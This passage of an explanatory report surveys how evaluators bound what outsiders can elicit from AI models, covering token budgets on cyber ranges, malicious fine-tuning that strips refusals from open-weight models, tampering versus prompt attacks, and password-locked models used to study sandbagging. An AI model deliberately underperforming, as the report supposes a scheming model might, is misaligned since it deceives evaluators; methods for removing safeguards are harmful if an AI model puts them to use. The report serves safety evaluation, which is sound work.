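A companion study, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to attack. One was a corporate network with a 32-step attack, and the other was an industrial control system with a 7-step attack. Progress again rose linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, without levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, and this required no particular technical skill from the person running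 the model.

That last detail matters for the bound. A novice may be unable to build a good scaffold, but can raise a spending limit.

The 59% gain seems to be relative. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of the corporate attack at 10 million tokens, and about 16 in the runs of up to 100 million tokens in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The best single run in the original study reached step 22. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, even with a large budget.

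The high end of these curves is based on few runs. AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each at up to 100 million tokens, but several other models only five times. Mythos Preview finished the corporate attack in three of its ten runs and was still improving at the token limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished it in six of ten runs and completed the industrial range in three of ten. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Against a real target, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and spoil the next one, in which case the attempts are not independent and the formula above gives too high a figure.

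### Seven benchmarks

AISI researchers then checked whether the effect extends beyond cyberattacks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran three generations each of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five public benchmarks. They added existing results from AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks and the corporate cyber range, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have results on all seven.

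Every model in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold, made five attempts at each task under each of two feedback conditions, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The feedback after each submission showed whether the answer was right in one condition, and only that it had been saved in the other. Compaction began when the context passed 130,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Average gain (points) |
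|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain on the two software benchmarks looks small because it is measured from the top of the usual range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on these two benchmarks from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied by 11 points between models.

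McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if, at the end of the tested range, it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. On the cyber range, the curves for two of the five models had flattened by 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low level, and the later version of Mythos Preview near the top. These two results qualify the earlier finding of no plateau.

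All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, but this does not quite show that a budget of ten million tokens is useless there. The software ended an attempt when a monitoring model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent. Without feedback, this rule ended every HealthBench attempt before the tokens ran out. A different setup might have helped the models improve further, or shown that they could not.

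Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Further submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. Even the lower figure applies only to a user who can spot the right answer, because McFadyen and colleagues credited the model if any of its submissions was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

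The best way to divide a token budget also depends on the task. With the same total number of tokens, ten short attempts solved 60.6% of Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 41.7% for one long attempt. On FrontierMath the difference was less than three percentage points, and three of the newest models did worse with the budget split ten ways. An evaluator who wants to find the highest score a model can reach has to try both.

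McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound. They used one simple scaffold without more sophisticated search methods, so even where their curves are flat, someone with better tools may still get higher scores from more computation.

### A bound needs a budget

Each of these scores is one point on a curve. To turn such a score into a ceiling on a third party T, the evaluator has to name a budget, B(T), that T is unlikely to exceed. Let best(S, B) be the best score among the tested schemes when the total spending on a task is at most B. The bound then becomes:

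reach(T) ≤ best(S, B(T)) + d

B has to cover everything T spends on the task, including failed attempts. Suppose a run costs $10, about AISI's average, and has a 2% chance of breaking into a particular system. A hundred runs cost $1,000 and have an 87% chance of at least one success. Reporting "2% at $10 per run" would be accurate but would badly mislead anyone worried about an attacker with $1,000.

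Irregular's measure, cost per success, divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes, which comes to $500 in this example. As the limit on each run increases, the cost per success usually falls at first because more runs finish, then rises as runs that won't succeed use more tokens. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the limit with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending. That limit is sensible for estimating the typical cost of an attack but too low for estimating a ceiling on what attackers could elicit, since an attacker who wants one particular system may willingly pay more than the minimum.

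One guide to how large B(T) should be is the cost of a skilled person doing the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that over a wide range, models use more tokens on bigger tasks much as people use more hours, so the cost stays at a roughly constant fraction of the human cost. Returns level off only beyond that range. AISI's data are consistent with this. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the fewest tokens that any model needed grew with the human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times the tokens. As a result, the longest tasks are the first to exceed a fixed budget. No model finished the corporate cyber range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

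AISI estimates that the range would take a human expert 20 hours (Folkerts and colleagues had estimated 14). At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $2,000 of labour. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for the range study, presumably per attempt, which is 4% of the human cost. An attacker could spend ten times as much and still pay less than half of what the expert would cost. Someone who cannot find a willing expert might pay more than $2,000, so the human cost is a reasonable starting point for B(T) but not a firm limit.

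An evaluator can't count on a state having a small compute budget, so it needs evidence that more compute has stopped raising the score. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model complete harder tasks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives some grounds for hope, because performance in its data levels off past a certain number of tokens in every release period. METR (2026) likewise draws the curves for AI agents as flattening sooner than those for people on most current tasks, but allows that this could change. In MIRI's data, however, the largest useful budget also grows over time, so a budget that was enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

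Many published scores cannot support a bound of this kind because their sources don't state the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on their seven benchmarks, and 42 did not give one.

### Extending the line

When testing at B(T) is too expensive, an evaluator may extrapolate from cheaper runs. Suppose that a model scores 18% with 1 million tokens per task and 30% with 10 million, a gain of 12 points for a tenfold increase. If the score keeps rising in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget, then:

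score(B) = 30% + 12 points × log₁₀(B / 10 million)

The forecast score is 42% at 100 million tokens and 54% at a billion. If the danger threshold is 45%, the forecast reaches it at about 178 million tokens, which would cost $178 per task at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. The evaluator could defend a claim that someone with $100 to spend on each task would stay below the threshold, but could not defend the same claim about someone with $1,000. If prices then fell by 90%, the claim about the $100 user would no longer hold, because $100 would buy a billion tokens.

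A line drawn through only two measurements is sensitive to errors in either one. If each score could be off by four points, the slope could be anywhere from 4 to 20 points, and the forecast for a billion tokens anywhere from 34% to 74%. Measuring at more budgets narrows this range, provided that scores do follow a straight line.

It may not stay right. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at individual tasks instead of averages and found that each one tends to go from failure to success within a fairly narrow range of budgets. The smooth average comes from adding up many such steps. Imagine ten tasks that need 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget solves one more task, so the average rises in a straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale. After 512 million tokens, the average stops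 rising because all ten tasks are solved.

The line therefore depends partly on which tasks the evaluator chose. It will overestimate the score if the remaining tasks are beyond the model at any budget, and underestimate it if many of them need slightly more than the evaluator tried. It is least useful for a single dangerous task. Someone who tested the 64-million-token task with 10 million tokens would see only failures, even though the model would complete it with enough tokens.

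### Progress looks faster with larger budgets

The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving, which matters to anyone who sets a margin by projecting a trend. AISI estimates time horizons for cyber tasks at 80% reliability, which is stricter than the 50% in METR's figures. It limits each task to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models on equal terms, and acknowledges that this understates what the newer ones can do. Under these conditions, it estimated in February 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

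When AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens for models from the past year, the trend became about 60% steeper. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling time as 40 to 50 days, compared with 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget. Over six months, a horizon that doubles every 75 days grows about fivefold, while one that doubles every 45 days grows about sixteenfold.

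This happened because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. At the frontier, the estimated horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The estimates at 50 million tokens need caution because they depend heavily on a statistical curve and a handful of long tasks. When AISI described its suite in its post on the pace of progress, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. AISI said in the same post that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a horizon.

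McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but they found little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks they analysed. MIRI found no consistent trend in the gain per token. The case for a faster trend at large budgets is therefore strongest in cybersecurity, where projecting from small-budget scores would probably leave too little margin for the next model.

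## Fine-tuning the model as an attacker would

Someone who holds a model's weights can change the model itself as well as its prompts, tools and budget. Most of the developer's protections then stop working. Users can trivially disable any filter that comes with an open model, and enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards inside it (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Training a model to resist tampering can at best make tampering more laborious.

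An evaluator who tests only the released version of a model may measure little more than its refusals. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with and without their safeguards. They call the difference in dangerous capability the safety gap, and found that it widened as the models grew from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. This is probably because larger models have more dangerous knowledge for their refusals to withhold.

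Attackers can also go beyond removing refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions fine-tuning that optimises a model for a harmful use. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that evaluators should judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it this way. They sort the people who might try into four tiers:

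- ordinary users, who rely on tools that others have published
- skilled developers, who can do light fine-tuning on a single server
- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build agents around it
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise are comparable to the developer's

A strong team can modify a model and publish the result. In the invented example with four elicitation schemes, the holder of the weights reached 80% and the chat user 20%. If the holder publishes the fine-tuned model and its scaffold, anyone able to run them can reach 80% too. For an open model, a novice's E(T) therefore includes the work of the most capable person willing to share it. The cost of running the largest models still provides some protection.

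### What each kind of training adds

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, which makes similar answers more likely. This is a quick way to change a behavior, such as refusing requests or misusing a tool. It is harder to use for difficult tasks because the evaluator needs access to a person or model that can do the task well enough to supply good examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The evaluator needs no example solutions, so the model can improve beyond anything the evaluator could have demonstrated. But the model has to succeed sometimes to learn from its successes. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each training task. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, about 81% of the tasks will produce at least one success. If the chance is 0.1%, only about 1.6%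 will. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks the model can already do occasionally, and evaluators often use supervised fine-tuning first to make those occasional successes possible.

Fine-tuning, like repeated attempts, is also limited by what can be graded. Software can check the answer to a capture-the-flag exercise but not a laboratory procedure, so evaluators in biology mostly have to train the model on written questions with known answers. This may improve the proxy score more than the model's ability to cause harm.

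### The gpt-oss study

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They called this malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes their methods and results.

OpenAI had already concluded that the unmodified model was below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The remaining question was whether an attacker could raise the model to that level through further training.

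Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss substantially further but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, the researchers used the training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They expected targeted improvements rather than a transformation because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

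They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, using a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. This brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero while maintaining the model's scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

They trained the model to use a web browser while it worked on biology questions. In early experiments, it was furthest from expert performance at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they created extra training tasks for that skill.

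They compared the result with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 below High in both biology and cybersecurity.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
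| ProtocolQA (mistakes in published protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (mistakes in unpublished protocols) | Worse | Better, by a statistically significant margin |

The released model scored zero on the Gryphon questions because it refused them all, but after extra training it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. On ProtocolQA, the trained model stayed below the expert baseline of 54%. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

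Training helped much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. Its score on those rose slightly, but within the 95% confidence intervals, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. On five simulated networks, all the models scored 0% unless they received hints.

The two biggest sources of improvement in biology did not help here. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It made no attempt to use its browser 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches.

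### Null results and 367 attempts

The researchers tried several other ways to raise the scores. In biology, they had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer. This made no difference, much as it had done little for the mathematics problems described earlier.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI tried supervised fine-tuning of gpt-oss on successful solutions by an internal predecessor of o3. They also had gpt-oss rephrase those solutions first, in case it was struggling to imitate an unfamiliar style. Neither version helped, and neither did letting the model propose several next steps and choose the best. No technique of this kind added more than four percentage points.

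To estimate how many repeated attempts an attacker would need, Wallace and colleagues adapted the formula for independent attempts from the previous section:

share of challenges solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Fitting this curve to the measured scores gave an estimate of 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. The exponent α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If α is 1, the formula is the ordinary one for independent attempts. If it were 0.5, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones.

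Wallace and colleagues call this a naive estimate. The curve always approaches 100%, so the estimate assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. If the model can never solve some of them, the true number could be much higher, or the model might never reach 75%.

They suggest that needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker who searches open-source code for flaws offline. Cost is unlikely to stop the attacker in their scenario. At an assumed $10 per attempt, 367 attempts would cost $3,670, less than 0.4% of a million-dollar budget. The estimated number of attempts needed therefore provides little protection against offline attacks.

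### How close this came to a worst case

Malicious fine-tuning shows what one team achieved, so strictly it provides a higher lower bound than ordinary testing. Tse and colleagues write that tests of this kind provide "tighter upper bounds", but the results support an upper bound only if the dominance condition also holds for the attackers in question.

OpenAI's team was a strong bounding adversary for most outsiders. Few of them have comparable training methods, and the researchers had better access to data than a typical attacker would. But Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have fallen short of the model's maximum:

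- The training sets were small and left out important skills. The cybersecurity tasks included plenty of cryptography, for example, but no previously unknown flaws in real software.
- The scaffolds were simple. Earlier research had improved results by using agents that delegate work to one another, and specialised security software might also have helped.
- The researchers did no additional pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. An attacker could add back documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

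The simple scaffolds seem the most serious of these for cybersecurity. A model that misunderstands a tool's time limit or mishandles its output may need a better scaffold more than further training. Project Naptime showed how much a better scaffold can help older models. The 0% scores on the simulated networks are also hard to interpret, because a model that nearly succeeded would have scored the same as one that was nowhere near succeeding.

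The study suggests that restoring the missing pre-training text might add little to gpt-oss's biology ability. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology-related text in several of gpt-oss's training sets, but had not done this for its closed model o4-mini, which was about as good on general benchmarks. After researchers removed the refusals from both, the two models also did about equally well in biology. This compares two different models, so it is weaker evidence than retraining gpt-oss on the missing text would be.

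The safety margin was probably larger in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI considered o3 well below High in cybersecurity. In biology, METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI, describes o3 as close to the threshold. o3 had exceeded the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss was about as capable as o3, modestly better elicitation might have brought it to High in biology.

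It is hard to be more precise because OpenAI has not published its threshold for the High level. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how much a better attacker would have to raise those scores to reach High.

METR's review did improve the study. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. In response, OpenAI reran ProtocolQA after fixing errors that had inflated the scores, added training on similar tasks, and stated its assumptions about the attacker. However, METR could only recommend changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review.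 METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The review also left out actors with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that version and benefit from training they could not have paid for. "Worst case" in the study's title therefore means the worst that one attacker could do with about the stated resources, starting from the original release.

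### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI's comparisons with o3 and with open models answer different questions. Absolute risk is the danger from what people can do with a model. Marginal risk is how much the model adds to what they could already do with other tools. In terms of scores:

marginal gain for T = T's reach with the new model − T's best reach with the models T already has

If the result is negative, the marginal gain is zero, since T can keep using the old models.

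Suppose a score of 50% on some test would indicate serious danger. A new open model scores 58%, and an existing one already scores 57%. The new model exceeds the absolute threshold but scores only one point higher than the existing model. A developer who considers only marginal risk could reasonably release it, because withholding it would protect almost nobody.

But every developer can make the same argument, and small increases can add up to a large one. If the best open model scores 40% and each new release adds three points, the fourth release will pass 50%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, although the model might add slightly to what open models could do in biology.

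That judgement was cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models. If a rival scores 45% as released and would score 55% after the same training, comparing it with a fine-tuned gpt-oss at 57% gives a marginal gain of 12 points when the true gain is 2. Leaving rivals untuned can therefore only exaggerate the marginal risk. Under-eliciting gpt-oss would understate it, and the study does not establish which error was larger.

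The baseline for marginal risk has risen a lot since then. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish its cybersecurity benchmark. A new open model must now be much more capable than gpt-oss to add anything to what attackers can already download.

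Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much the two measures can differ. The company assessed its open model Beam against 12 other open models and rated its risk as "Limited" because it found no material change relative to comparable models. On a molecular biology test where a score of 33% beats the median expert, Beam scored 48.5%, but seven of the other models scored higher.

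The protocol for Beam's biology tests specifies recommended settings, high reasoning effort and a standard scaffold for agent tasks, but it doesn't include fine-tuning. Three of the four knowledge tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, so the scores may understate what someone could get from a version without refusals. The rival models have the same disadvantage, so the ranking is more useful than the scores.

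Published studies that apply malicious fine-tuning to open models released in 2026 are hard to find. Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and Z.ai, say developers should treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing weights. They write that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 before Z.ai published its weights, but they don't mention whether anyone fine-tuned it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of practices in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly.

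### Whether tampering covers untested prompts

Fine-tuning might also help evaluators bound what users can get from a closed model. If fine-tuning brings out at least as much capability as any prompt could, evaluators can use the fine-tuned score as a ceiling on what people can elicit by changing only the prompt.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested the idea on models that had undergone "unlearning", or training meant to remove knowledge, in this case some knowledge of biology. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions at different stages of each. Adding one publicly released model gave them 65 versions. They then tried to recover the missing knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which changes the model's weights or internal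 calculations.

The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. The best version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%, roughly what guessing would achieve. The strongest prompt attack raised these scores to between 27% and 39%. The strongest tampering raised seven of the eight to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but the unlearning had badly damaged that model's general abilities.

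For each of the 65 versions, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning methods with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 (98%). They then repeated the comparison with prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 (92%). Both comparisons directly test the dominance condition with a margin of zero.

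Tampering attacks also helped predict how well prompt attacks would work. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when some were tampering attacks. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all 11 attacks and 65 models, so attacks that look very different may exploit much the same weaknesses.

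These results are encouraging, but the percentages are less precise than they look. All 65 versions came from a single base model, and versions made with the same unlearning method closely resemble one another. If the eight methods were treated as independent cases and fine-tuning had beaten the prompt attacks in all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. The drop from 64 to 60 with unfamiliar prompts also suggests that new prompt attacks will sometimes beat fine-tuning. The counts also don't show by how much those attacks beat it, which an evaluator needs to know to set the margin.

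The results from unlearning also may not carry over to ordinary under-elicitation, where usually nothing is suppressing the ability. On the original model, the best prompt attack raised the score from 70% to 75%, while the best tampering attack raised it only to 71%. This is a small difference on a single model, but it makes sense because a little fine-tuning is very good at undoing suppression. Without suppression, fine-tuning has less to undo, and a good prompt may help more.

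Che and colleagues ran similar tests on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts. With only nine models, they found no clear evidence that the success of tampering predicted the success of prompts.

### Teaching a capability or revealing it

When fine-tuning raises a score, the model may have had the ability all along, or the training may have taught it. In the unlearning experiments, the models probably had the ability already. They came from a model that scored 70%, and for six of the eight methods a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. So few examples are unlikely to have taught that much biology. Che and colleagues also trained some versions on unrelated encyclopaedia text. The success of that training correlated with the success of prompt attacks, as one would expect if both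 brought out existing knowledge.

An evaluator with an ordinary model has no such history. One option is to give the same training to a weaker model known to lack the ability. Suppose the main model rises from 20% to 60% and the weaker one from 20% to 30%. The training apparently adds about 10 points' worth of new ability, so the main model probably had much of the other 30 already. But a stronger model may also learn faster, so this comparison isn't conclusive. Researchers have also deliberately hidden abilities in models to see how reliably training recovers them.

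In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Removing refusals reveals knowledge the model already has, while the browser provides outside information. The extra practice at finding mistakes in protocols may have taught the model something new, though not enough to match the experts.

When setting an upper bound for a third party who can do the same training, it hardly matters whether the training taught the model a new ability or drew out one it already had. If an attacker can raise the score from 40% to 65%, the bound must be at least 65%. The evaluator needs to know what the training costs and who could carry it out.

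Whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it matters more for people who can't do the training. An API user can only send prompts, which may reveal an existing ability but are less likely to replace long training. If the evaluator taught the model most of what it can do, the fine-tuned score may be far above what that user could elicit. Similarly, Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have, so their result may overestimate what a novice could achieve alone, though not what a novice could do with a fine-tuned model published by an expert.

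Keeping dangerous material out of the training data can be a safeguard, because an attacker then has to teach the model that material instead of merely removing its refusals. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole scientific fields has made some models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, but they cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering did not work. Even when filtering succeeds, an attacker can supply the missing information through documents or a search tool while the model is working, as Tse and colleagues point out.

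Whether fine-tuning teaches a model new capabilities or reveals existing ones also affects the marginal risk of releasing it. If the capabilities come nearly all from the attacker's data, the same data might produce an equally dangerous model from any of several open models, and the new release adds little risk. If the training mainly reveals capabilities from the developer's own pre-training, the release adds more. Testing this requires giving rival models the same training, which Wallace and colleagues say they did not have the capacity to do.

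## Testing elicitation methods on models with known hidden abilities

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model and its score rises from 40% to 60%. The evaluator would see the same result whether the model's true maximum was 62% or 95%. Trying an elicitation method on an ordinary model therefore can't show how much of the model's ability the method misses.

Researchers get around this by training a model that does well on a task to hide its ability behind a password, as in the password-locked models mentioned earlier. They can then check an elicitation method in four steps:

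1. Measure the score with the password, which serves as the known ceiling.
2. Measure the score without the password.
3. Apply the elicitation method without using the password.
4. Calculate how much of the difference the method recovered.

The calculation is:

recovery = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 20% without the password, 70% with it, and 60% after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has recovered 40 of the 50 percentage points that were hidden, or 80%.

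The password stands in for whatever hides a real model's ability. Sometimes evaluators haven't found the right prompt. In other cases the model may be sandbagging. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer that hides its model's abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions, and a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own aims. Sandbagging could also happen by accident, if training meant to remove a dangerous ability only suppresses it. The cause hardly matters for a bound on third parties, since a user may find the right prompt in any of these cases.

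### How many examples training needs

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model on four main tasks unless given a password. They then fine-tuned these models on good answers from another source.

| Task | Problems | Source of the good answers | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | GPT-4 | Close to the ceiling |
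| Mathematics | 12,500 | GPT-4 | Close to the ceiling |
| Explaining a mistake in code | 3,726 | Reference explanations | Well below the ceiling |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Correct answers | Close to the ceiling |

On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, but multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. This may be because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

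The shortfall on code explanations probably came from the fine-tuning examples. The model originally learned this task through reinforcement learning, which made it better at the task than fine-tuning on the reference explanations could. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead used the unlocked model's own answers as examples, which a real evaluator would not have, they got very close to the ceiling on every task.

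The quality of the training examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their ceilings, regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic used examples from an earlier Claude model to fine-tune Claude 3 for tests of dangerous capabilities. A low score after such training is weaker evidence than it seems that a model lacks the capability.

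Evaluators may have good examples for only some of the tasks they care about, but in these experiments that was often enough. Training on one branch of mathematics improved performance on the other branches as much as training on all of them did. Fabien Roger's talk *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* (2025) reports that, for a model locked on both mathematics and code, training on code alone raised the mathematics score to nearly 28%, compared with about 30% after training on mathematics. Transfer between subjects was less consistent on the multiple-choice questions.

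Greenblatt and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to try to recover the abilities without any good examples. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 solutions per round, a program picked the best 64, and the researchers trained the model on those before the next round. This recovered most of the ability on code and code explanations, as long as the locked model had some success at the start. It worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never solved the problems. It failed when the locked model began by producing random text.

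### Circuit-broken models

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) introduced a harder test that uses circuit-broken models. Ordinary password-locking trains only the model's answers, while circuit-breaking also trains its internal representations to differ when the password is absent, which makes the hidden ability harder to recover.

*The Elicitation Game* compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering. Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes a prompt, without altering its weights. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models, while steering failed. On code, only fine-tuning worked for the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

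An evaluator who tested prompting only on multiple-choice questions would have judged it adequate, and would then have underestimated the same kind of model on code. This matters because many tests of dangerous knowledge are multiple-choice, while an attacker usually needs a working program or a complete plan.

Steering may be worth reconsidering as an elicitation method. *The Elicitation Game* steered models by adding a fixed vector to their activations. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, instead found the direction in which activations differ between good and bad performance, then set the model's position along that direction to its value during good performance. This recovered between 94% and 101% of the performance gap on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On three models released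 with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

Le and colleagues also show why a weaker intervention can fail. In one small model, the position was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers moved it from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, a position of roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero moved it only 29% of the way and recovered just 26% of the gap. An evaluator who stops slightly short of the threshold gets almost no sign that a stronger intervention would work, which is another reason to distrust the regularity assumption.

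However, Le and colleagues took the values for good performance from the password-locked models with the password in the prompt. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who has the password does not need an elicitation method. It instead uses readings taken after the evaluator has written the beginning of the model's answer, which partly restores the ability. Le and colleagues say a few examples of good performance could also supply the values, but their main results do not show how well steering works for an evaluator who lacks the password.

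Their method also failed on circuit-broken models, and a steering direction they found for one cause of underperformance did not work for another. Fine-tuning has worked better so far. Steering is still worth adding to evaluations of open-weight models, because it takes little compute and anyone with the weights can do it too.

### One example on a larger model

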